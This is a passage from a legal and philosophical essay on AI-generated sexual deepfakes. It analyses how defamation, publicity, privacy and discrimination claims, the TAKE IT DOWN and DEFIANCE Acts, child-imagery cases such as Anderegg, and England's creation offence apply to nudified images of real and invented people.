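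A legislature that relied on the silencing claim would need evidence of how hearers understand speakers. Researchers could play the same recorded refusal or denial to people who had seen the relevant images and people who had not, and ask what the speaker was doing. Answers such as "joking" or "playing along" would support the claim. "Lying" would suggest lost credibility instead, and "refusing, but he didn't care" would count against the claim. The state would then have to show that the images caused any difference between the groups. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected California's restrictions on violent video games partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation.

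Intimidation is easier to prove because targeted women can say what they stopped doing and why, and dated posts or job records can support their accounts. The Minnesota testimony about two missed months of work is evidence of serious harm, but it would need that kind of detail to show that the woman had withdrawn from speaking.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court said that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". A state that defended a nudification law as a way to give women a larger share of public debate would conflict with that principle. It would do better to use evidence of a woman's withdrawal from debate to show one of the injuries the image caused her.

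## Sharing a false sexual image of a real person

When the man sends the nudified picture to his coworkers, he wrongs his colleague in particular. That wrong is separate from the harm of lowering women's status as a group, which was the Indianapolis ordinance's main concern and the harm that Easterbrook's argument about mental intermediation addressed. Either harm can occur without the other. For example, a film in which fictional women enjoy being raped may make life worse for women in general without wronging any particular person.

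It is hard to say exactly what the man has done to his colleague. Lawyers and philosophers have given five main answers: he has told a lie about her, taken her likeness, violated her sexually, discriminated against her as a woman, or invaded her privacy. One way to tell these answers apart is to suppose he writes "FAKE" across the picture before sending it, so that nobody in the office is deceived.

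### A lie about her

Defamation law treats the picture as a false statement. The colleague would have to prove that he showed it to other people who would take it as fact and that it damaged her reputation. Since she is not a public figure, she would usually also have to prove that he was at least careless about the truth. In *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004), Iowa's Supreme Court held a deputy sheriff liable for libel after he emailed people an altered photograph in which a fellow deputy seemed to be baring her breasts.

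The label defeats this claim. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), a magazine had run a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother, with a note telling readers not to take it seriously. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the story, and the Supreme Court held that, as a public figure, he could not recover for emotional distress instead. Unlike Falwell, the colleague is a private person and her body is not a public issue, so she could probably still sue for emotional distress if the conduct was outrageous and her distress severe, though she would no longer be suing over the lie.

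Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, argue that a deepfake can harm its target through speech even if nobody believes it. A deepfake is a realistic recording, altered or generated by software, of something a real person never did. They imagine a politician whose opponents circulate a deepfake of him having sex with a pig. Most viewers know it is fake and laugh, but interviewers keep alluding to it until he calls a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, meaning that someone has illegitimately forced him into a speech act he did not want to perform. They compare it with the confessions that the Chinese Communist Party demanded under Mao. It is nearly the reverse of Langton's silencing, in which a woman cannot perform the speech act she wants to perform.

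A clear label weakens this harm a good deal, since the sender has already denied that the image is real. Some of the harm remains because labels get lost as people copy pictures, and the colleague may still feel she has to say she had no part in the image. The comparison with Mao's China is strained, though, because the politician can stay silent and face ridicule.

Their most speculative harm, "panoptic gaslighting", depends even more on doubt. They cite an experiment in which people who saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and they suggest that a long campaign of slightly altered recordings could destroy someone's trust in her own memory. This is a serious worry for videos of ordinary events, such as an evening in the pub, but a woman who has never posed nude is much less likely to start believing that she did.

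### Taking her likeness

Most states let a person sue someone who uses her name or face for his own benefit, a claim that lawyers call appropriation or the right of publicity. Labelling the image as fake is no defence, because the man has used her face whether or not it fools anyone. But the claim has little to do with sex. It would apply just as well if he used her face to advertise a travel agency, and in many states it would apply better, because courts there look for commercial gain and he made none from the sexual image. Damages also tend to depend on the market value of a person's image, which is high for a film star and close to nothing for an office worker, although the office worker may suffer more.

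Congress has considered a national version, the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right over AI-generated replicas of a person's voice and likeness and make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work. The Senate Judiciary Committee was due to vote on it on 18 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

### A sexual violation

Rini and Cohen's other account, which they call virtual domination, fits the colleague's complaint better. On this account, someone invades a woman's autonomy by representing her in sexual encounters she never agreed to. They describe forum users who casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular acts. Some of these men asked for ex-girlfriends or acquaintances. The users could have found plenty of pornography with willing performers, so using that particular woman without her agreement was presumably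 part of the appeal. The early videos wronged two women, because they put one woman's face on another's body without the consent of either. The label does not address these wrongs, because none of them depends on deception.

In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) reaches a similar view from feminist media theory and calls the wrong "visual coercion". Mahr's best example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. In 2018 people circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in retaliation for her outspokenness. Few of them believed it was real, but she still received a great deal of sexual abuse and many rape threats. Mahr adds that victims of both real and fabricated images report feeling violated much as they would after a sexual assault, with anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

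Ayyub's case is good evidence that a fake can do great harm without deceiving anyone. It is weaker evidence for Mahr's claim that perpetrators often want mainly to assert power over the woman. Few perpetrators explain their motives, and a man who posts a picture in a group chat may be thinking mostly about how the other members will react.

The comparison with assault is also limited, because the man shows other people a picture rather than touching his victim, and this is why a free-speech question arises. But consent matters in both cases. The law lets consent decide whether a sexual act is a crime, which explains why a nudified picture of the colleague seems so much worse than an equally false picture of her asleep at her desk.

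### Discrimination against women

Mahr thinks that treating each picture as an isolated violation misses a pattern. One early nudification app was trained only on pictures of women's bodies, so it could make convincing nude images only of women. On this view, the developers had decided in advance that women's bodies were available for this use.

*Only Fake Words* (Yong, 2025), an undergraduate paper at the University of British Columbia, applies MacKinnon's theory directly to deepfake pornography. Yong argues that it endorses sexual coercion just as conventional pornography does, falsely constructs women, and silences them, so the law should classify it as discrimination rather than protected speech. Yong also faults MacKinnon for concentrating on what happens to women during filming and neglecting how pornography shapes people's sense of themselves and others.

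Labeling the picture "FAKE" corrects the impression that this woman posed, but not the idea that women's bodies are there for men to use. Viewers of ordinary pornography already know that the performers are acting, so the harm to women as a group easily remains despite the label. But Yong's reliance on endorsement brings back the viewpoint problem that defeated Indianapolis's anti-pornography ordinance. A law that protects any identifiable person avoids that problem, and if nearly all the victims are women, it will still mostly help women.

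### Privacy in the state courts

Courts have mostly relied on privacy when upholding laws against sharing intimate images without consent, but those cases involved real pictures. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists six states whose highest courts have upheld such laws (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont). Most of those courts applied strict scrutiny.

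In the Vermont case, Rebekah VanBuren found nude pictures that another woman had sent to a man in a private Facebook message, and she posted them publicly from his account. She later asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson". The state argued that such images were either obscene or such an extreme invasion of privacy that the First Amendment did not protect them. The Vermont Supreme Court rejected both arguments (Justia, *Vermont v. VanBuren*). It declined to predict that the US Supreme Court would recognise a new unprotected category, so it applied strict scrutiny. It upheld the law, which the trial judge had struck down because civil penalties might have worked as well. The law covered only people who knowingly disclosed an image without consent and meant to harm, harass or coerce the person in it, and it exempted matters of public concern.

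The Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Casillas* (2020) concerned a man who used his ex-girlfriend's television login to get into her other accounts. He found a video of her having sex with someone else. She warned him that sharing it was a crime, but he sent it to 44 people and posted it online. The state first argued that all the images its law covered were unprotected. The court disagreed, because the law might cover a husband who, against his wife's wishes, shares a picture of her breast-feeding, which nobody could call obscene. It also refused to create an unprotected category for invasions of privacy, partly because the existing categories depend on the content of speech, not on how someone transmits it. The state argued in the alternative that the law was content-neutral and needed only intermediate scrutiny. The court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the law.

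In *People v. Austin* (2019), a woman whose engagement had ended sent relatives nude pictures of the neighbour her fiancé had been seeing. The Illinois Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, because it found that the state's law was content-neutral and regulated a purely private matter. It considered the law content-neutral because the same picture would be legal to share if the woman in it had agreed. The court upheld the law even though the law did not require any intent to harm.

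The Illinois reasoning gives legislatures more room but is harder to defend. Consent decides whether sharing a particular nude is legal, but the law never applies to a picture of someone fully dressed, so a judge has to look at the picture to know whether the law applies. *Chiles* now counts against the Illinois view too. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide* argues that strict scrutiny is a poor fit for these laws, and the argument has some merit, since the test exists mainly to stop governments from suppressing ideas. Still, Vermont and Minnesota show that a carefully drafted law can survive strict scrutiny. A legislature that wants its law to last would do better to copy them than to hope for a more lenient test.

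### Whose body is it?

These rulings protect a woman's choice about who sees her body. The judges in *Casillas* wrote that a naked body is "generally known to others only by choice" (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Minnesota Revenge Porn Law Upheld*). They were quoting *Lake v. Wal-Mart* (1998), an earlier Minnesota case about shop employees who circulated a customer's nude holiday photograph. But the nudified colleague's coworkers have seen only a model's prediction of what her body looks like.

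The traditional privacy claims fit this badly. A claim for publicising private facts requires a fact, and the picture reveals none about her body. Many states recognise false light, a claim for publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone, but labelling the picture as fake would probably defeat it, and Minnesota's court declined to recognise the claim in *Lake*. The criminal laws have a similar gap. Minnesota's law required that the offender knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances in which he obtained or created the image. If the man took the colleague's picture from her public profile, a defence lawyer would argue she had no such expectation.

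VanBuren herself benefited from this kind of argument. The Vermont court upheld the law but let the dismissal of the charge against her stand, because the state had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep her pictures private. The two were not in a relationship, and he had not promised to keep them private. If a woman can lose protection by sending real nudes to a man with no duty to keep them private, a privacy law offers little to someone whose fake nude was made from a holiday photo she had posted.

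A court could interpret privacy more broadly, as a person's control over whether other people see her sexually, which a realistic fake removes much as a leak does. The *Casillas* judges also relied on the harm to victims, including depression and post-traumatic stress, and Mahr's evidence suggests that fakes cause similar injuries. This is enough to argue that the state's interest is compelling. But a legislature could write a clearer law by basing it on realistic sexual depiction without consent instead of on secrecy, roughly as Congress has done.

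### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a U.S. federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. It has separate offences for authentic images and "digital forgeries". For an authentic image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For a forgery, they must show instead that the image was published without that person's consent.

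In both cases they must also prove that:

- she did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- he intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children, and the elements of the offense differ between the two. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime. Consent to making an image does not count as consent to publishing it.

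The voluntary exposure requirement makes sense for real pictures but fits forgeries awkwardly. If an actress has appeared nude in a film, a defendant might argue that she had already exposed what his fake shows. The better answer is that she exposed herself in the film scene, not in the one he fabricated, but the wording leaves him room to argue.

The law is also unclear about images labelled as fake. A forgery has to be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. If the word "FAKE" is part of the picture, a defendant can argue that no reasonable person would mistake it for a real one. Prosecutors can reply that the test concerns how the body looks, and that otherwise people could avoid liability by adding one word, even though the law's harm requirement does not depend on deception. The prosecutors' reading fits the law's purpose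 better, but courts usually interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

That principle also affects the man's message to his coworkers. Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court using the dictionary meaning might decide that emailing a picture to one person is not publishing it, although at least one federal court has treated private Twitter messages as publishing. Sending the picture to several coworkers is more likely to count as publishing than sending it to one, and posting it on X would clearly count.

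### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The request must be signed, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, or that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not apply to email, so it may not help with pictures emailed around an office.

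The Act's removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while its criminal section lists forgeries separately. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could conclude from this that platforms need not remove forgeries. It also gives the better argument, that platforms must remove them because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

Critics make the opposite complaint, that the duty is too broad. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims over the removal, and the Act gives the person who posted it no way to appeal. Two days is little time to find out whether the person pictured consented, so a cautious company will delete whatever people ask it to. The risk of deleting a lawful picture is small with a realistic nude of an office worker and larger with news photographs or a couple's disputed art project.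 The Act also leaves open whether Section 230 protects a platform that refuses a removal request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It opened a complaints website on the day the duty began, after writing to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). Later that month, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification and said that violations could cost up to $53,088 each (FTC, 2026). In the letters, the FTC said that the companies appeared to have no process for requesting the removal of images on their platforms, but did not accuse them of breaking the law by undressing people. A nudification service that only delivered pictures privately to its users might therefore have little to remove. In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report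 a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reported that he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims with calls, messages and posts. A&E reported that he sent videos to one woman's boss and coworkers, an extreme version of the office example.

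Strahler received 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. Most of that must come from the other crimes, since the Act allows no more than three years for a single publication offence. The case shows that prosecutors will use the new offence alongside older ones, but it gives little indication of how they would treat a man who sent one picture and made no threats. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, there was no trial to test the Act's unclear terms.

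In June 2026 federal agents seized two web addresses that had hosted hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women. This was the first such seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Both addresses contained the word "fake", so visitors were very unlikely to think the pictures were real, but a federal judge still found probable cause to believe that the sites were breaking the law. This suggests that labeling images as fake may not protect a publisher. The evidence is weak, though, because a judge normally issues a warrant without hearing from the other side.

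### The DEFIANCE Act and the right to sue

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly give the colleague a right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets victims sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). If a prosecutor does not take her case, she has to rely on state law.

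The DEFIANCE Act would change this. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the text that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026 would let a person in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it, while knowing that she had not consented or recklessly ignoring whether she had. She could claim $150,000 without proving her losses, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. She would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym. The bill would cover a picture even if it carried a label, which resolves the question that the criminal law left open.

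Like the Minneapolis ordinance, the bill would let a woman sue without waiting for a prosecutor. It is closest to the defamation claim that Dworkin and MacKinnon added in 1988, except that she would not have to prove that the picture subordinated women.

The House of Representatives had not voted on the bill by 17 November, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Hilton says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that unless the House acts before its December break, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

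### When the person in the picture is a politician

A rule against all pictures that use someone's likeness without consent would prohibit much political satire, because satirists don't ask candidates for permission to mock them. Several states came close to such a rule in their laws on election deepfakes.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California then passed a law that allowed lawsuits over materially deceptive election media, and exempted satire only if it carried a prominent label. The label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He thought the state had less restrictive options, including speech in reply and existing defamation law. The satirical website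 the Babylon Bee challenged Hawaii's law, which had a similar exemption for labelled media, and a federal court struck it down too.

Minnesota's election law fared better. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, though she did not rule that it was constitutional. She held that Kohls could not challenge the law because it covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe, and his were obvious parody. She found that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long, as xAI later did with the nudification law.

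These laws treat the wrong as a lie to voters. If voters know that the recording is fake, the harm is mostly gone, so a label or a public denial is a sensible remedy, and judges can reasonably ask why the state needs more. Harris could reach every voter in the country with a denial within a day. Neither remedy does much for the nudified colleague, because her coworkers have seen the picture whatever she says about it. The rulings are therefore less of a threat to intimate-image laws than they look, but they do show that lack of consent is not enough by itself to justify a law. The colleague's case is different because the picture is also sexual, realistic and of no public importance.

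A realistic sexual deepfake of a politician, made as satire, is a much harder case, as with Rini and Cohen's video of the man and the pig. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, prosecutors would have to prove that "what is depicted" is not a matter of public concern. Taken literally, this helps the satirist, because voters would care if the event had happened. A court would do better to ask whether the picture contributes anything to a public debate. *Falwell* protects crude sexual mockery in words, and a cartoonist who draws a naked governor is safe because nobody would mistake the drawing for a photograph. A satirist who uses a lifelike nude would have to explain what the realism adds to the joke.

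Exempting all public figures would leave unprotected the women these pictures are most likely to drive out of public life, though it would be simpler. Mahr cites sexual deepfakes of Harris and of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, as attempts to discredit women in office. The women on the seized sites included heads of state, legislators and government officials, and the judge still issued the warrant.

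## Making an image without sharing it, and images of nobody real

Suppose the man generates the nude of his colleague, looks at it and never shows it to anyone. Laws against sharing such images do not apply to him. He has communicated nothing to anyone, so it may seem odd to call what he did speech.

American courts would very probably call it speech anyway. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Supreme Court said it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming expression. Otherwise a government could ban note-taking while leaving newspapers alone. The man is also the picture's audience, because he receives it from the company's server. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs partly because people have a right to receive information and ideas from any source.

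That argument fits a chatbot's answer about history better than it fits the nude, which is a model's guess and gives the man no information about his colleague. But the Supreme Court has applied the right to receive information to films that contained almost no ideas.

### Obscene films in a desk drawer

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film, which police had found while searching his house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. Georgia could punish people for selling obscene films, but it had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" what to read or watch. The state had argued that it was protecting people's minds from obscenity, but the Court held that a government may not try to control private thoughts.

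In the early 1970s the Court held that the right to keep obscene material does not include a right to sell, import or transport it, even for private use. This limit affects people who generate images through a hosted service, because the company has to send them the picture, which is unnecessary when someone runs a model on his own computer. If the picture is obscene, the company may be committing a crime by sending it, even though the user can lawfully keep it.

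*Stanley* also helps the man in the office less than it seems to. Georgia was trying to protect Stanley from his own films, and nobody argued on behalf of the people who appeared in them. A law against making the nude, by contrast, would protect the colleague.

### Why the law treats images of children differently

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who sold an undercover officer two sexually explicit films of young boys. The Supreme Court held that a state may ban such films whether or not they are obscene. Making them requires the sexual abuse of a child, the film is a permanent record of the abuse, and its circulation adds to the harm. Sales also give people a reason to make more. The Court thought the films' value very slight, and suggested that a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

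In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court extended this to possession at home. A man prosecuted over four photographs relied on *Stanley*. The Court replied that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to control his thoughts, and could pursue everyone in that market, including the final buyer.

Congress then went further in 1996, banning any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated pictures made without photographing a child. The Supreme Court struck down this ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The law did not require the images to be obscene, so it could have reached a film of *Romeo and Juliet*. And *Ferber* rested on how the films were made, not on what they communicated, so its reasoning did not apply to images made without a real child.

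The government also argued that such images encourage paedophiles to abuse children. The Court answered that speech cannot be banned merely because it tends to encourage crime, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and abuse. Easterbrook had said much the same about pornography and rape.

Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. One provision covers obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. Another covers computer images "indistinguishable" from real abuse images, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that no real child was involved.

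### A real child's face on another body

In October 2023, sexual images of girls as young as 14 circulated at Westfield High School in New Jersey. Another student had made the images with AI from innocent pictures. Nobody had abused the girls in front of a camera, the situation the Court considered in *Ferber*, but they were real children and everyone at school knew who they were.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects such images. In *Free Speech Coalition*, it said that altered pictures of identifiable children affect real children's interests and are "closer to the images in *Ferber*". It did not rule on the separate part of the 1996 law that covered them, because nobody had challenged that part.

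Lower courts have filled the gap in two ways. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the conviction of Clifford Mecham, who had put children's faces on adult bodies. It held that the First Amendment does not protect the pictures because they harm a child's reputation and emotional health. But it sent the case back for resentencing because a sentence increase for sadistic images did not apply when no child had taken part in a sex act. According to *No Child Was Harmed in the Making of This Video*, a law review comment on the case, the Second and Sixth Circuits also treat altered images as unprotected.

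The comment contrasts them with the Eighth Circuit, which held in 2014 that an altered image was protected speech because nobody had abused a child to make it. The court still upheld the ban under strict scrutiny, as the Minnesota Supreme Court later did in *Casillas* for real intimate images of adults.

In *State v. Zidel* (2008), a summer camp photographer had put campers' faces on adult bodies. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the state could not punish mere possession of the pictures, because a child suffers "no demonstrable harm" from a picture that its owner keeps to himself.

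*The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), a student note in the *Alabama Law Review*, argues that courts reach different answers because they have different harms in mind. If the harm is physical abuse, altered images cause none. If it is the false impression that the child took part, only realistic images cause it, and only when somebody sees them. The note argues for a third account, in which using a child's image for sexual gratification violates her dignity whether or not she ever finds out. Only this account clearly covers an image that is never shared.

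A dignity theory has drawbacks. The note concedes that at trial, jurors may see a picture that only the defendant had seen, and the child may learn that it exists. The theory's limits are also unclear. If using someone's image for gratification is wrong in itself, even a clumsy pencil sketch of them seems to be wrong, and the note does accept bans on unrealistic pictures.

A 2012 Sixth Circuit case gives the theory some support. A lawyer had altered stock photographs of two girls to show courts how easy it is to fake child pornography. He said openly that the pictures were fakes, yet the court upheld $300,000 in damages against him. However, he had displayed the images in court, so the case was not about images kept private.

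### *United States v. Anderegg*

The most important ruling so far on privately held generated images concerns images of children who do not exist. In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user who appeared to have sent generated sexual images of children to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home. They allege he had made hundreds of realistic images of young children with a model running on his laptop. The government concedes that none of the charged images shows a real child or can be linked to one.

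Prosecutors charged Anderegg under the PROTECT Act's obscenity provision with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and separately with transferring obscene material to a child under 16. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, he asked the court to dismiss the production and possession charges, arguing that he had a right to produce and possess the images at home. In 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

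On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which had struck down the Indianapolis ordinance, agreed with Peterson. Its opinion, reproduced in full in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), has two steps.

The court first asked whether *Stanley* covered the facts. The government said it did not, because Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the model from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also wanted to confine *Stanley* to obscene material about adults, but the judges thought the case depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

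The judges then asked whether the government had a reason strong enough to override the right, as it had in *Osborne*. The government offered four reasons, and the judges held that the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in *Free Speech Coalition*. They admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to today's models but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

This second step is open to criticism. The 1996 law failed partly because it reached speech that was not obscene, whereas the provision used against Anderegg reaches only obscenity. An argument too weak to justify banning *Romeo and Juliet* might be strong enough for material with no serious value. The best reply is that *Stanley* protects obscenity at home even though it has no protection elsewhere, so the government needed new evidence. As the judges pointed out, it had repeated its old arguments.

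The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, and anyone who generates an image at home has also produced it. If Peterson was right that *Stanley* does not protect production, prosecutors can usually charge production instead, which carries a minimum sentence of five years. The right to possess an image would then do little to protect the person who made it. The Seventh Circuit did not have to address this oddity because only the possession charge was before it.

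Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, have called for the doctrine to change. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court could not have imagined generation on this scale in 2002 and should reconsider its reasoning. In November, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) called on the Court to clarify the law.

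### Can an image of nobody still do harm?

*Generated images can make real abuse harder to investigate and prosecute.* If a jury cannot tell a generated image from a photograph, a man who owns photographs of real abuse can say he thought they were, or might be, generated. Investigators may also spend months searching for a child who does not exist. Two of the three *Anderegg* judges, John Lee and Joshua Kolar, took these problems seriously in a separate opinion. They cited the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such images from platforms and says that generated ones strain police resources, and a warning that abusers may edit real photographs to look artificial.

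In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, thought this might change if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a child was real. That is now much more plausible, so I would not rely much on the 2002 ruling. But difficulty of proof justifies banning only images that could pass for photographs. The PROTECT Act offers a narrower remedy by making the defendant prove that no real child was involved, which is easier for someone who has kept records of how he generated the picture. The Court had doubts about this approach too, because it makes a speaker prove his innocence.

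One argument is that generated images come from abuse. Lee and Kolar also cited a finding that a major dataset for training image models contained hundreds of images of real abuse. If models need such material, demand for generated images could create demand for real ones, and *Osborne* would apply.

No court has yet had the evidence to test this argument. A model's ability to produce such an image doesn't prove that it was trained on abuse, since it may combine adult nudity with ordinary pictures of children. And if contaminated training data taints a model's output, it taints all of that output, including landscapes. People who collect the real images and train on them already commit a crime, so the law can reach them directly. The argument is far stronger against someone who adapts a model using photographs of a known victim, because the results may resemble her, in which case they depict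 a real person.

*Abusers show them to children.* The Seventh Circuit accepted that abusers show sexual images to children to make abuse seem normal, and Congress found in 1996 that generated images carry the same risk. Prosecutors say that Anderegg sent his to a minor. The Supreme Court objected that a state cannot keep material from adults on the ground that a child might see it, when it can punish the adult who shows it to the child. Anderegg, for example, faces a separate charge for the transfer. Supporters of a possession ban can fairly reply that by then a child has already seen the images.

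The government's other two arguments concern the images' effects on the people who possess them and on the market. On the first, the Seventh Circuit read some of the research itself and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That does not show that the images led to the conduct, and the figure covers people convicted under laws aimed mainly at images of real children. In 2012 the Commission had said that most research did not find that viewing such images, without other risk factors, causes sexual offences.

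The Supreme Court called it implausible that generated images would sustain the market for real ones. It reasoned that if the two were interchangeable, few people would risk prison by abusing a child. But the Court was assuming that people abuse children to make pictures. Many abusers presumably take pictures because they are already abusing a child, and generated substitutes would not stop them.

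### England and Wales punish the making

In England and Wales, the man who makes a deepfake nude and keeps it private commits a crime. On 15 January 2026, while X was still restricting Grok, the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the regulations for the new offence (Davies-Jones, 2026, *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*), which took effect on 6 February.

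Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as section 66E. A person commits it if:

- he intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of another person;
- she does not consent to its creation; and
- he does not reasonably believe that she consents.

The image must appear to be a photograph or film that shows her as an adult in an intimate state. A drawing does not count, and neither does retouching a real nude photograph in a way that reveals nothing more.

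The mental element is in the words "intentionally" and "reasonably". A man who asks for an ordinary portrait and unexpectedly gets a nude has not created the nude intentionally. A man who sincerely but carelessly assumes that his colleague wouldn't mind is guilty, because the court decides whether his belief was reasonable by looking at all the circumstances, including what he did to find out. His motive is irrelevant under the law as passed. The government's 2024 proposal would have required prosecutors to prove that he intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to obtain sexual gratification, so a man who said he did it as a joke could have had a defence.

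The defendant can still avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is currently six months. Prosecutors have up to three years from the offence to bring a case, which makes sense because the victim may discover the crime late.

Asking for such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody creates it. If the man asks a hosted service for one and it refuses, he has still broken the law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since made it an offence to make or supply a tool for generating such images.

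The creation offence covers only images that appear to show adults, while older law covers images of children. Since 1994 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" (a computer image that looks like a photograph) of a child, whether or not the child exists. A 2009 Act extends the ban on possessing indecent images of children to some drawings.

### Four private pictures

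Suppose, then, that a man generates each of these pictures on his own computer and shows it to nobody.

| Picture | Who is harmed | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude of a real colleague | The colleague, at least if she finds out or it leaks | No federal crime unless he publishes or threatens to; whether a state may ban the making is unsettled | Crime since 6 February 2026 |
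| Nude of an invented adult | Nobody identifiable | Protected; he could keep it at home even if it were obscene | Generally lawful, except for some violent pornography |
| Sexual image altered to show a real child | The child | Federal crime; appeals courts have upheld the ban, but New Hampshire's court protects mere possession | Crime |
| Sexual image of an invented child | No identifiable child; perhaps others, indirectly | If obscene, he may possess it at home under *Anderegg*, but prosecutors can charge production; if not, *Free Speech Coalition* protects it | Crime if it looks like a photograph |

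An image of the invented adult is the easiest case, because the only interest a state could claim in banning it is the one that *Stanley* rejected. An image of the colleague is the hardest, because a law against making it would protect a real person, as *Osborne* required, but producing it doesn't involve the abuse that made *Ferber* an easy case.

An American state that copied the English offence would probably face strict scrutiny, because whether the law applied would depend on what the picture shows. The man's lawyer would argue that punishing people who share such pictures is a less restrictive way to protect the woman. The state could answer that sharing takes seconds and cannot be undone, and that women often cannot find out who has their pictures or whether anyone has passed them on. This is a good practical argument, but it relies on the risk of later sharing, and under *Free Speech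 Coalition* a government may not ban speech because it makes a later crime more likely.

The state would do better to argue that making the picture already wrongs her. On Rini and Cohen's account of virtual domination, the man wrongs her by using her in a sexual scene she never agreed to, even if nobody else sees it. But the same reasoning seems to condemn a private sketch, or even a daydream, and no American legislature could punish those. A generated nude differs from a daydream mostly because somebody else could see it and take it for a photograph, so the argument again depends on risk. Minnesota's law also covers unshared pictures, but it avoids part of this difficulty by regulating the service that makes them instead of the man who keeps them.

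## Whether an image generator is a tool or a form of expression

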